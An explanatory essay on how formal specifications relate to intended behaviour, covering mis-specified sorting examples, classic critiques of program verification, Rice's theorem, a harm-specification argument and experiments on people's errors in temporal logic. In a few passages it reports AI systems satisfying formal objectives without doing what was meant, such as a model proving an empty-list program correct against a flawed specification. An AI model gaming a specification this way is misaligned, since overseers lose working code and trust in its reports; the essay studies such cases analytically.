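# Formal specification and intended behaviour: what errors in programs and proofs show for AI systems

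## What a formal specification fixes and what it leaves open

A formal specification states what a computer system must do, or must never do, in a language whose grammar and meaning follow explicit rules. Software engineers have used formal specifications for decades, but only for a small share of software, because they take a lot of work. More people have become interested in them now that large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, write code faster than anyone can review it. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, imagine people one day writing only specifications while machines write the programs. Other researchers want to state the goals or limits of AI systems themselves in a formal language, because an instruction in ordinary English often has more than one reading.

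Giving an AI system goals with exactly one meaning would not guarantee that it does what its makers meant. Programmers have been in roughly this position since the first programs. A program in a well-defined language has one meaning, but it can still do things that nobody wanted. How much a single meaning would help depends on which errors a formal language removes.

### The basic terms

A formal language has explicit rules for which strings of symbols are well formed and what each of them means. School arithmetic comes close, since the convention that multiplication goes first gives 2 + 3 × 4 only one value, 14. A sentence is ambiguous if its language allows it more than one meaning, and formal languages exist largely to prevent this. Wing, in *A Specifier's Introduction to Formal Methods*, calls a method of developing software formal if it has a sound mathematical basis, which a formal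 specification language typically provides.

*Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), an issue of the software newsletter Computer Things, gives a one-line example in the programming language Haskell, `inc x = x + 1`, which adds one to a number. The line above it, `inc :: Int -> Int`, is already a small formal specification. It requires the program to return a whole number when given one. Haskell checks this automatically, but it can't check a stronger specification such as "for every whole number x, inc(x) is greater than x", so somebody has to prove that one.

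A proof is a series of steps from definitions to a conclusion, each allowed by a stated rule. Here the definition gives inc(x) = x + 1, arithmetic gives x + 1 > x, and so inc(x) > x. This proof covers infinitely many inputs, which testing cannot do. In *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, Wolfram searched through very simple Turing machines (a minimal mathematical model of a computer) and found one that correctly adds one to every number from 0 to 14 but turns 15 into 20.

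A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, is a program that checks each step of a proof written in a formal language. The Lean course notes *Week 9*, for instance, contain a sorting program of a few lines and a proof about it, and Lean rejects the file if a step doesn't follow.

Outside formal methods, "correct" means something like "free of bugs", but within the field it means that the code conforms to its specification. Computer Things shows how weak this guarantee can be with the program `inc x = x - 1` and the specification `Int -> Int`. The program is provably correct because it takes an integer and returns an integer, even though it subtracts where it should add.

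### From intention to behaviour

Intended behaviour is what the people responsible for a system want it to do, whether or not they have written it down. Typically, somebody writes a requirement in ordinary language, and somebody turns it into a formal specification. A programmer or an AI system then writes an implementation, which is the program that is supposed to satisfy the specification. Finally, the program runs on a physical machine and affects the people around it. Each of these steps can go wrong in a different way.

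| Link | What can go wrong | What checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to written requirement | Ambiguity, or something left out | Validation |
| Written requirement to formal specification | Specification error | Validation |
| Formal specification to implementation | Implementation error | Verification |
| Implementation to behaviour in the world | A false assumption about the machine or its surroundings | Tests and observation of the running system |

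Verification checks that a system meets its specification, here usually by mathematical proof, while validation checks that the specification matches what its author intended. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, credit the distinction to the software engineer Barry Boehm, who described verification as building the product right and validation as building the right product. They point out that a verifier takes only the specification and the code as input, so it can't check the specification against the English requirement.

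A request in English can be ambiguous. Lahiri's *Intent Formalization* gives the example "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one reader will expect [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps a single 2. Another will expect [1, 3, 4], which drops every number that occurs more than once. Lahiri gives two formal conditions that allow only the second reading. Every number in the result must occur exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input must be in the result.

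Whoever writes the formal conditions has to choose one reading of the request, and if the user wanted [1, 2, 3, 4], the conditions are just as precise but wrong. The ambiguity has then become a specification error, meaning that the specification has one clear meaning, but not the one its author (or here, the author's client) intended. The two conditions are also looser than they look. They count occurrences in the input but don't restrict order or repetition in the output, so [4, 3, 1] and [1, 1, 3, 4] both satisfy them.

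An implementation error is a difference between what a program does and what its specification requires. If the specification is "add one", Wolfram's machine has an implementation error at 15. But Wolfram notes that a program has no bugs relative to itself, so whether a fault counts as an implementation error depends on what somebody put in the specification.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how AI coding agents wrote security software and proved properties of it, including a component for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. The SSH standard prescribes the order in which certain values go into the computation of each encryption key, and the agent swapped two of them. The verifier still accepted every proof, because the proofs for that component established only the absence of run-time errors such as overflow. The program therefore met its specification but violated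 the standard. The opening exchange between the two computers succeeded, and the fault was discovered only when the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

That leaves the last link. Jackson, in *The meaning of requirements*, argues that requirements don't directly concern the machine at all. They concern the environment into which somebody installs it. A proof about code reaches that environment only through things the proof takes for granted, which together make up the trusted base: the proof checker, the compiler, the hardware, and whatever assumptions the authors state. Philipp's proofs, for example, are about source code, and an unverified compiler translates that source into the instructions the processor runs. Even the little proof about `inc` has an assumption in it. It treats whole numbers as unlimited, whereas Haskell's `Int` has a largest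 value, and adding one to that value in practice gives a negative number. (Whether a mathematical proof can establish anything about a physical machine is an old philosophical dispute.)

### A worked example: sorting a list

The requirement is "sort this list of numbers". A natural first attempt at a formal specification is that the output is in ascending order:

for all positions i and j in the output, if i < j then output[i] ≤ output[j].

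A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list satisfies the specification for every input. An empty list has no positions, so no pair of positions breaks the rule. The proof is about one line long. Amster and colleagues use this example to show what a verifier can't detect.

If a sorting specification requires only ascending order, also requiring the output to be as long as the input doesn't fix it. A University of Washington lecture slide, *Another classic mis-specification*, shows a program that overwrites the list with 1, 2, 3 and so on up to its length. The result meets both requirements. The program would even pass a test on the input [5, 3, 1, 4, 2], because the correct output is [1, 2, 3, 4, 5].

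What the specification lacks is the condition that the output is a rearrangement of the input, with the same items occurring the same number of times. The definition in *Week 9* has both parts:

for every list xs, sort(xs) is in ascending order, and sort(xs) is a rearrangement of xs.

*Theory Sort*, a specification for the proof assistant Isabelle, has the same two conditions. They exclude the empty-list program, because [] is not a rearrangement of [5, 3, 1, 4, 2]. They also exclude the overwriting program, because it violates them on inputs such as [7, 7, 2]. For plain numbers, the two conditions fully determine the output, since any collection of numbers has exactly one ascending arrangement.

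The second condition is easy to get slightly wrong. Bursuc and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with machine-checked proofs. One specification, in Lean, was meant to describe sorting a list and removing repeats. It tied the output to the input by requiring, roughly, that a number is in the result if and only if it is in the input and occurs exactly once in the result. If the result is empty, both sides of the "if and only if" are false for every number, so the condition holds. A model wrote a program that returns the empty list and proved the program correct. Putting the count inside the "if and only if" lets a program drop any numbers it likes. Moving it into a separate condition that nothing in the result repeats would have prevented this.

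Experts can miss this kind of error too. Lahiri describes a case in which expert reviewers had labelled as "strong" a specification for finding the common elements of two lists. It required everything in the result to be in both lists, without repeats, but it did not require everything in both lists to be in the result, so the empty list satisfies it too.

Even the repaired sorting specification leaves a good deal open, most plainly running time. A program could try every possible arrangement of the list until it found one in ascending order, and its output would meet both conditions. Twenty different items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, so checking them all at a billion a second would take about 77 years. Philipp also notes that a program can compute exactly the right function and still leak secret keys through how long it takes, a flaw that can't be found by proving things about its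 outputs.

The two conditions also leave open the order of equal items. This order doesn't matter for two 7s in a list of numbers, which are interchangeable, but it can matter for two e-mails from the same sender. Someone who sorts a mailbox by date and then by sender probably expects each sender's messages to stay in date order. A sorting program that keeps equal items in their original order is called stable, and stability needs a separate condition. *A bargain for mergesorts* (2024), a work on machine-checked proofs about one family of sorting programs, proves stability separately from rearrangement. It then derives the result expected in the mailbox example, that sorting by one criterion and then by another gives the same list as sorting once by the second, with the first used to break ties.

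A specification for sorting can require stability and limit running time, but somebody has to think of each requirement first. That is manageable for sorting because people have studied it for decades and textbooks list the properties that matter. An AI system's goals will rarely come with such a list.

### One meaning and the right meaning

People discussing formal languages tend to conflate the claim that formality removes ambiguity with the claim that it ensures intended behaviour.

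Let S be the set of programs that satisfy a specification, and let I be the set of programs its author would accept. A formal language defines S exactly, so every program is either in S or outside it. Verification shows that a particular program is in S. But the author wants a program in I, and membership in S guarantees this only if every program in S is also in I. The rules of the language can't show whether this condition holds, because they define only S.

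Lahiri calls a specification sound if it doesn't reject valid programs (all of I lies in S), and complete if it rejects incorrect ones (all of S lies in I). "The output is in ascending order" is sound but badly incomplete. A specification that required "strictly ascending" order and kept the rearrangement condition would be unsound. No program could satisfy it, because the list [3, 3] has no strictly ascending arrangement. That error would probably surface quickly, because every attempted proof would fail. Incompleteness is more worrying because the proofs succeed and nothing looks wrong.

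Checking S against I is hard partly because I exists only in people's heads. In Lahiri's view, only the user can finally say whether a specification is right. Some of what users want is also hard to state formally. Computer Things discusses several verified versions of "leftpad", a small program that pads a text on the left to a given width. The proofs establish that the output has the right number of characters, by some definition of a character. But people usually want the lines to look aligned on the screen, which depends on the font.

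The first claim is almost true by definition, though people can misread a formula that has only one meaning. The second is empirical and depends on how often specifications fail to capture the intended behaviour, how often programs don't meet their specifications, and how often the trusted base fails.

Several kinds of evidence bear on how formal specifications relate to intended behaviour. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued over what a proof of correctness can establish, and psychologists and software researchers have run experiments on people who read and write formal languages. Other work has counted defects in ordinary software and examined failures in formally verified systems and errors in published mathematics. More recent evidence comes from audits of the formal statements that researchers give to AI provers and coders, and from cases where AI systems satisfied a formal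 objective without doing what their designers wanted.

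## Arguments about what a proof of correctness can establish

People began proving programs correct almost as soon as there were programs. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, attributes early proofs about small programs to John von Neumann and to Alan Turing (in 1948). By the late 1970s verification was a research field with its own programming languages, and it had started to attract critics, whose arguments are still the main ones against expecting too much from a proof.

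### Proofs that nobody reads

The best-known attack came from De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. Their main argument goes roughly like this:

1. A written proof gives little reason, on its own, to believe a theorem. Mathematicians come to believe it because other mathematicians read the proof, rework it, generalise it and use the result elsewhere.
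2. Proofs about programs are long and dull, so nobody reads them. Nobody reuses them either, because even a one-line change to the program may invalidate the proof.
3. Proofs about programs therefore never go through the process that makes mathematical proofs believable.
4. So they can't raise anyone's confidence in a program.

To support the first premise, they describe two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. The evidence favoured the Americans only after a third group produced a proof that agreed with theirs.

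The second premise is true, but it matters much less than it seemed to in 1979. W. D. Maurer, a computer scientist who worked on verification, answered it in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), a collection of readers' letters. He pointed out that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces, because people trust the compiler. People can treat proofs the same way if they use a proof assistant, which checks every step however long the proof is. They still have to scrutinise the checker, but it is a single program that many users run on many different proofs. They also have to read the statement that the proof establishes, which is often far shorter than the proof. Machine checking therefore leaves much less for the social process to cover.

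De Millo and his co-authors also predicted that an automatic verifier would never print "VERIFIED" for any real-life program of sufficient size. The prediction failed fairly quickly. *Program Verification*, a survey by Boyer and Moore, lists two mechanically verified programs, a compiler of around 3,000 lines and a network communications interface of over 4,200. Philipp's AI agents now write both the code and the proofs. Leslie Lamport, who had written one of the 1979 letters, later wrote in a note to his *Letter to the Editor* that the critics had made excellent observations but drawn some wrong conclusions, partly by comparing a sensible engineering approach with the most naive version of verification.

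Some of those observations don't depend on who reads proofs, and these have held up better. A client's requirement is informal and a program is formal, so at some point somebody has to take an informal step from one to the other. Maurer conceded this, and agreed that nobody can prove what users want. He expected the bugs in verified programs to be like that of a program that sends out a cheque for $0.00 because nobody had said it shouldn't.

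De Millo and colleagues add that real specifications are enormous. The French national railway's payroll, for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. Joshua Turner, another of the letter writers, argued that a machine-readable specification is really a second program, and that the people who write it will make the usual programming mistakes. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, which draws on the company's specification work for clients, describes large systems as having too many partial specifications, none of which match each other.

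De Millo and his co-authors replied to Turner by asking why anyone should write the program at all if specifications are less error-prone than programs. The program is still needed because a specification can state what is wanted without giving a usable way to get it. The two sorting conditions, for example, fit on one line and don't mention any method of sorting. A specification can therefore be simpler than its program, but how much simpler depends on the task. For the railway payroll, the specification may be hardly any simpler.

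### The moon over Thule

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of incoming Soviet missiles. The people who met to assess the threat didn't believe the report, because the system was new and Khrushchev was in New York. The station's radar had picked up its own signals reflected off the rising moon. Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that a proof of correctness would not have prevented the false alarm.

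Smith's first premise is that every program works with a model, a simplified description of some part of the world. Some traffic lights, for example, work on the assumption that vehicles contain plenty of metal and cross a junction at a certain speed. Smith mentions cyclists whose bicycles don't trigger the detectors, and a tractor that was only halfway across when the cross traffic got a green light. His second premise is that the specification and the program use the same model. A proof then shows that anything that obeys the program also satisfies the specification. Because both are descriptions within the model, the proof can't show whether the model fits the world, where the program's actions take place. Smith would therefore drop the word "correctness" and call what the proof establishes "relative consistency".

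If the designers at Thule had used a model in which the sky contained only missiles, they could have proved that the system raises the alarm exactly when a certain kind of echo comes back, but the moon would still have set it off.

A defender of verification can reply that the designers should have described the system's surroundings in the specification, as Jackson's view of requirements suggests. They could have written down the assumption that only a missile returns an echo like this, and proved that every alarm means a missile if the assumption holds. The proof would have been valid even though the assumption was false, but an astronomer who read the assumption might have objected to it.

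Smith partly agrees. He grants that trying to prove something forces people to spell out their model, and that the attempt often turns up bugs even when the finished proof wouldn't. But he doesn't think anyone can list every assumption. His example is a contract for a refrigerator, which might specify the temperature range, power consumption and cost without mentioning that the refrigerator shouldn't throw projectiles when someone opens the door. It's also easy to require too much. A good refrigerator won't stay between 3 and 6 degrees if its owner puts a running toaster inside.

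He also gives a simpler example of a specification error. A program must split a number C into A and B so that A × B = C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification but is useless. If the specification's author adds that neither A nor B may be 1, a program that returns −1 and −14 still meets it. Requiring both to be greater than 1 would exclude that too, but then no program could satisfy the specification when C is prime.

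### Proofs about physical machines

While Smith worries about the world outside the computer, the philosopher James Fetzer objected to proofs about the computer itself. His *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) distinguishes an algorithm, which is an abstract procedure, from a program that a machine can run. Mathematicians can prove things about algorithms because these are logical structures. A running program is a physical process, and people learn about physical processes only from experience, which never gives the certainty of a proof. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable way of guaranteeing program performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

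Fetzer's article set off a furious exchange. In *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven colleagues called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said that it attacked a straw man, since nobody in the field claimed to offer absolute guarantees about hardware. Fetzer answered that C. A. R. Hoare, one of the field's founders, had claimed this when he wrote that all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be deduced from its text.

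*Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (Barwise, 1989) quoted the same sentence from Hoare, and the mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to point out that the quotation left out the words "in any given environment", which Hoare had used about executing a program. Barwise replied that this didn't settle the matter, because "environment" could mean the actual machine or a mathematical description of it. Fetzer is right that the claim is false if Hoare meant the machine, but if he meant the description, the claim is true, and it is useful to the extent that the description is accurate.

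Other replies played down the gap between proofs and physical machines. Bevier, Smith (a different Smith) and Young used the example of an AND gate, a circuit that outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. They said that real gates occasionally misbehave but match the mathematical function closely enough for Fetzer's objection not to matter much. If we could learn nothing about physical objects from mathematical models, they argued, physics would be impossible too. Dobson and Randell treated a proof as evidence that a program will run correctly, because it excludes certain kinds of error. Barwise saw verification as ordinary applied mathematics, in which every conclusion about the world depends on how well some model fits. He thought that models of computers were better than most. He was more concerned about models of the people who use a system and the place where they use it, and called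 modelling the solar system "a piece of cake" by comparison.

Fetzer's conclusion is true but not very informative. It applies equally to a processor that makes one mistake a century and to one that makes a mistake every hour. Anybody deciding whether to rely on a verified system wants to know which of these they have, and they can find out only by measurement. Fetzer denied thinking verification useless. He told the ten researchers that he objected to people pursuing it in the false belief that it could guarantee performance.

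### The argument from error rates

A simpler argument needs no theory of models or machines:

1. Every program in a well-defined formal language has exactly one meaning.
2. People who write in such languages still regularly produce programs that do things they didn't intend.
3. So having exactly one meaning doesn't ensure that a statement means what its author intended.

The argument is valid. A single program that surprised its author, such as the sorting program that returned an empty list, is enough to refute the claim that writing something in a formal language guarantees that it matches what the author intended.

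Formal languages may still help even though people make errors in them. To find out, we'd have to compare the error rate among people who use them with the rate among similar people who give the same instructions in English. Similarly, cyclists in helmets still suffer head injuries, so helmets don't guarantee safety, but we'd have to compare cyclists with and without helmets to judge whether they're worth wearing.

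The second premise has a further problem if it rests on bug counts from ordinary software, because those counts mix implementation errors, which a proof can exclude, with specification errors, which it can't. Richard Hill, who wrote statistical software and contributed one of the 1979 letters, thought the specification errors were the serious ones. In his experience, testing could find the serious implementation errors, whereas a wrong specification often meant rewriting much of the system. He cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations, which spent 40% of their maintenance time on enhancements for users and only 17% on emergency fixes and routine debugging. The survey is weak support for his view, since users also ask for enhancements because they have changed their minds.

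Mathematicians mostly write proofs in prose with formulas, so errors in published mathematics are stronger evidence about how well people check long arguments than about formal languages.

### Some arithmetic

Simple arithmetic shows how much a proof can add when it covers only one link in the chain from intention to behaviour. The figures here are illustrative, and nobody measured them. Suppose that the written requirement captures the intention with probability 0.9, that the formal specification captures the requirement with probability 0.9, and that the assumptions about the machine and its surroundings hold with probability 0.95. Suppose also that an unverified program meets its specification with probability 0.7. The chance that everything holds is

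0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.7 ≈ 0.54.

If verification raises the last figure to 0.999, the overall chance of success rises to about 0.77. The chance of failure halves, from 46% to 23%, which is a big improvement from work on one link. But even if that link were perfect, the total would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95, which is also about 0.77. Raising either of the 0.9s to 0.95 would bring it to about 0.81.

Multiplying the figures like this is right only if each one is the chance that a link holds given that the earlier links held. If each figure is instead the overall chance that its link holds, the result depends on how much the failures coincide. The chance that everything holds is then between 0.45 and 0.7 without the proof, and between 0.75 and 0.9 with it. The low end of each range applies if failures never coincide, and the high end if they coincide as much as possible. The proof helps in either case,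 though the amount varies a lot.

A long specification makes matters worse, because every clause is another chance to go wrong. If a specification has 50 clauses and each is wrong 2% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. This figure is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumption about the 50 clauses | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|
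| Errors are independent | 36% |
| Clauses form ten groups of five, and each group is right or wrong together | 82% |
| All 50 are right or wrong together | 98% |
| Errors are independent, and a later check catches and corrects half of them | 61% |
| Errors are independent, and a later check catches and corrects nine in ten | 90% |

The average number of wrong clauses is one in each of the first three rows. Correlation only gathers the errors into fewer specifications, so that most have none and a few have many. Whether that is better depends on whether anyone notices the few with many errors.

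De Millo and colleagues argued that proving a program consistent with its specification has value only if people derived the two independently. In real projects, they said, people revise each in light of the other. Their claim is too strong, since a programmer who writes both will still catch slips, such as an overflow. But if she has misunderstood the client, she will probably put the misunderstanding into both, and the proof will still succeed. The same presumably applies when one language model writes the specification, the program and the tests.

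The chain calculation also holds each link fixed while another is improved, but improving one link can change the others. If Smith is correct that attempting a proof exposes muddle in the specification, verification improves the specification too, and the calculation understates its value. Verification can also weaken other safeguards through what De Millo and his co-authors call the Titanic effect, in which people who believe that a system can't fail remove the parts that would have limited the damage. The designers of Euclid, a language intended for verified programs, made no special provision for handling run-time errors, reasoning that verified programs shouldn't have any. At Thule the warning system was wrong about the world, and the people assessing its report stopped the error from doing harm. A proof that the software was correct would have been a poor reason to remove that human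 check.

### What Rice's theorem limits

Computer science has some impossibility results about checking programs, but they are easy to overinterpret. Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is about properties of what programs compute, such as "sorts every list correctly". If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

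No procedure can tell, for every program, whether it sorts every list. Suppose one could. Take any program P, and build a program Q that runs P, throws away the result, and then sorts its input by some reliable method. Q sorts every list if P stops, and outputs nothing if P runs forever. Applying the procedure to Q would therefore reveal whether P stops, but Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

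The proof relies on a clear definition of sorting, and the two conditions would serve as that definition. The difficulty lies entirely in checking whether a program meets it. Rice's theorem would still hold if everyone could state their intentions completely and without error, so it can't be a reason they are unable to.

Even for checking, the theorem leaves a lot of room. It excludes a procedure that handles every program, and people normally want to know about one. Maurer complained about critics who had argued, in effect, that because nobody can prove of all halting programs that they halt, it is futile to prove it of any. He gave an example of his own. A colleague couldn't see how to prove that a short sorting program always stops, because its position in the list, I, wandered back and forth between 1 and 100. Maurer was a mile down the interstate when he thought of counting U, the number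 of pairs of items in the wrong order. The quantity 2U − I + 99 is a whole number that never goes below zero while the program is running its loop. It also falls on every pass:

- If the program leaves two neighbouring items alone and steps forward, I rises by 1 and the quantity falls by 1.
- If it swaps them and steps back, U and I each fall by 1, so the quantity again falls by 1.
- If it swaps them at the start of the list and steps forward, the quantity falls by 3.

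If every step of a program lowers a whole number that can't go below zero, the program must eventually stop. No general procedure can find such an argument for every program, but once a person or an AI system has found one, a proof assistant can check it mechanically. Developers can also write in restricted languages that make checking easier, or use tools that sometimes return "don't know". Someone who wants a safe program can refuse to run any that comes without a proof.

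### Is a complete specification of harm impossible?

An impossibility result about stating intentions would matter much more to this question than Rice's theorem does. In *What is Harm?*, Young (2025) claims to have such a result, namely that nobody can completely specify harm for an AI system if what counts as harm is settled outside the system's specification.

Suppose O is the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and I is the content of the specification. In information theory, the entropy H(O) measures how uncertain somebody is about O before seeing the specification, and the mutual information I(O;I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that I(O;I) is always strictly less than H(O), so some uncertainty about harm always remains.

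The proof sketch is by contradiction. A perfect specification would fully determine O, but O is external to the specification and so contains information that the specification lacks. Therefore, no specification is perfect.

Whether the proof's first step holds depends on what "external" means. If it means only that the facts about harm are settled outside the specification, the step doesn't follow. When someone tosses a fair coin and writes the result in a notebook, the coin is external to the notebook, yet the notebook contains the coin's full one bit of entropy. If "external" means that O contains information missing from the specification, the step is true but assumes the theorem's conclusion, because the gap between H(O) and I(O;I) is, by a standard identity, exactly the uncertainty about O that remains once the specification is known.

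As a supporting argument, Young also conjectures that any ambiguity in a concept like "harm" makes perfect alignment impossible. The premise is that H(O) is greater than zero, and the conclusion is that the gap is too. The coin is again a counterexample, since its entropy is one bit and the gap is zero. Young proposes to measure H(O) by how much people disagree about which cases are harmful. This disagreement is reasonable to measure, but if it arises because people hold different values, it isn't clear that there is a single true classification for a specification to miss. Young acknowledges that others could challenge the proof's assumptions about formal systems and external reference.

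So the strong conclusion, that a complete specification is mathematically impossible, depends on the assumption, which makes the argument circular. Even without the theorem, Young's examples make it plausible that nobody will manage to write a complete specification of harm, which is a weaker conclusion. Chemotherapy can be harmful for one patient and right for another. Doctors may disagree about whether to treat five people with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries. People discover some harms, such as bias in an algorithm, only years after they start using a system.

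Safety also doesn't require completeness in Young's sense. The theorem is about labelling every case correctly, but a safety rule can be useful even if it forbids some safe actions along with the dangerous ones. A lift that never moves with its doors open will sometimes stay still when moving would have hurt nobody. The rule misclassifies those cases, so it has lost information in Young's terms, but it still prevents the accidents it was meant to prevent. This works less well for a system whose inaction can also do harm, as in an emergency ward, because a rule that forbids too much is dangerous there too.

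## Experiments with people who read and write formal languages

The argument from error rates requires data on how often people fail to say what they mean in a formal language. Experimenters can collect such data by asking people to write an English sentence as a formula and checking whether the meaning is the same, or by showing them a formula and asking what it allows. Many recent experiments use linear temporal logic, which is popular in verification and robotics and has few symbols.

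### A small logic of time

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a formal language for statements about how a system behaves over time. It treats a run of the system as an endless sequence of states. Its formulas contain simple conditions such as "the red light is on", joined by "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then" (written →), plus four operators about time:

| Formula | True in a given state if |
|---|---|
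| always(x) | x holds in that state and in every later one |
| eventually(x) | x holds in that state or in some later one |
| next(x) | x holds in the state right after it |
| x until y | y holds in that state or a later one, and x holds in every state before then |

A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true in the run's first state. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, a set of slides about software that teaches LTL, give these two examples:

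`eventually(green-traffic-light)`
`not(cookie) until homework-done`

The traffic-light formula requires the light to be green at some point. The cookie formula forbids cookies before the homework is done, but it also requires somebody to finish the homework, because of how LTL defines "until". A child who never does the homework and never eats a cookie therefore violates the formula, though a parent who gave the same rule in English might think the child had obeyed it.

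### Translating between English and logic

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began studying how people understand LTL after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake when introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, although some of the audience knew LTL.

The researchers ran four rounds of surveys over two years. In round 1, 90 students on an applied logic course at an American university wrote questions and answered each other's, which showed where people went wrong. The later rounds reused the most productive questions. Round 2 went to 57 students on the next year's course, and round 3 to 29 researchers, most of whom worked at least partly in formal methods. In round 4, 11 students talked through their reasoning as they answered. The questions were about very simple systems, such as a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

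| Share of wrong translations | Round 2 (students) | Round 3 (researchers) | Round 4 (students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English into LTL | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| LTL into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |

People made mistakes about twice as often when writing formulas as when reading them. The gap may partly reflect how hard it is to mark answers in English. Greenman and colleagues point out that somebody can turn "red until green" into "red is on until green is on" without showing whether they know what the formula means. Their 28% error rate also comes from only 58 formulas. Even if the true rate is somewhat lower, it is high for people who have used LTL before and only have to describe three lights.

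The most common mistake in writing was to leave out an "always". In every round, each question drew at least one answer that lacked an "always" it needed. One question asked for a formula that says that whenever red is on, blue is on at the same moment or later. A correct answer is

`always(red → eventually(blue))`

and without "always" it becomes

`red → eventually(blue)`.

Here is a run that satisfies the shorter formula:

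| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | All later states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | off | on | off | off |
| Blue | off | off | off | off |

With no "always" in front, the formula only tests whether red is on in state 1. Red is off there, so the "if ... then" is true whatever happens afterwards. But red comes on in state 2 and blue never does, which the English sentence forbids. If red stood for smoke and blue for the sprinklers, a verifier would report that a building whose sprinklers never work satisfies the formula, as long as there was no smoke at the first moment.

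People probably drop the "always" because English rarely needs it. They read "If there's smoke, the sprinklers come on" as a general rule, not as a statement about one moment.

Ambiguous English questions caused some of the errors. "Blue will turn on", for example, can mean that blue is on at some point or that it changes from off to on. In round 2, 18 of the 285 answers were right on a reading that the researchers hadn't intended. Roughly 134 answers in that round were wrong, so this kind of ambiguity accounts for about one wrong answer in seven. After the researchers reworded the questions, round 4 had no such answers, but 47% of the formulas were still wrong, so most of the errors were specification errors.

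Participants also made mistakes with the word "until". Half the students in round 2 and nine of the eleven in round 4 overlooked that the second condition must eventually hold, as in the cookie example. Two of the researchers did the same.

Some mistakes came from the design of the notation. The students in round 2 used a version of LTL in which the word for "next" was `after`, so that `after red` meant "red is on in the next state". Several of them put `after` between two conditions, as people do in English. The software treated the blank space before `after` as "and", so it accepted the formula but gave it a meaning the student didn't intend. After the researchers reported this, the board of Alloy, the modelling language with the rule about blank spaces, agreed to make such formulas a syntax error, so that the computer would immediately report a mistake that nobody would otherwise notice.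 This change doesn't help with a missing "always", because the shorter formula is also valid and somebody might want it.

### How much does teaching help?

Greenman, Prasad and colleagues surveyed further groups in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. Some groups answered questions about LTL and a variant of it for finite runs.

| Group | Wrong formulas |
|---|---|
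| Students on a British course about self-programming agents, 2023 | 21% |
| Students on the same course, 2024 | 25% |
| Attendees of a research symposium on the variant | 34% |
| Beginners who had only a textbook to read | 66% |
| The same class of beginners after a lecture, on harder questions | 63% |

The groups answered different sets of questions, so small differences between the rows mean little. The symposium attendees also had only 15 minutes at first, though many finished later. But the gap between the British students and the beginners is large. The British course used these logics heavily, and its 2023 class also took the original LTL survey as homework. The class got 92% of the answers right on that survey, which included easier kinds of question as well as writing formulas. So people can get much better at this, apparently by spending a good part of a course on it. One lecture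 did little for the beginners, although the harder questions may hide some improvement.

### Judging whether a specification is good enough

When a contractor or an AI system writes a specification, somebody still has to read it and decide whether it captures what the people relying on it want. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well people do this.

The 62 participants were adults, mostly from the general public, with some from formal methods research groups. Each participant saw boards from a game of capture the flag, in which the blue side has to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red pieces that never move. Each board came with a specification, written in signal temporal logic (STL), that limited how blue could move. STL is related to LTL and adds numerical values and time limits. Participants chose one of three answers: every plan that meets the specification wins,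 some plan that meets it loses, or no plan can meet it.

This is the question of whether S, the set of plans that meet the specification, lies inside I, the set of plans that win. Unlike in most real projects, the rules of the game determine exactly which plans are in I.

Participants got 13.6 out of 30 right on average (45%), with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing between three answers would give 33%. However, half of the specifications in the pool were valid, meaning that they guaranteed a win, so the average participant did slightly worse than somebody who answered "valid" every time, who would be expected to get 15 right.

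People also tended to answer "valid". Most of their answers were right for valid specifications and wrong for those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and his co-authors suspect that people stop checking once they find one plan that wins. They also reanalysed the data from the 2022 LTL survey and saw signs of a similar bias, with people finding it harder to recognise runs that broke a formula than runs that satisfied it. This bias is worse for safety than the opposite one, because wrongly rejecting a good specification causes delay, whereas wrongly accepting a bad one lets it through to the verifier, which can't catch the mistake.

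The reviewers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. The 13 participants who knew formal methods well were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The others were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. Familiarity with formal methods correlated weakly with higher scores (a rank correlation of 0.28), and some participants who had it scored badly.

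The experiment also compared three presentations of the same constraints: a raw formula, indented English text, and a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the three. Of these studies, this one comes closest to comparing formal language with English on the same content. The result suggests that the main difficulty is working out everything a set of rules allows, rather than reading unfamiliar symbols. But the English was translated line by line from a formula, so the result is weak evidence about instructions originally written in ordinary English. With 62 participants, the experiment could also easily have missed a moderate difference in accuracy.

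Before the experiment, the researchers searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic as understandable to people. They found 25, none of which had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

### Making people show their work

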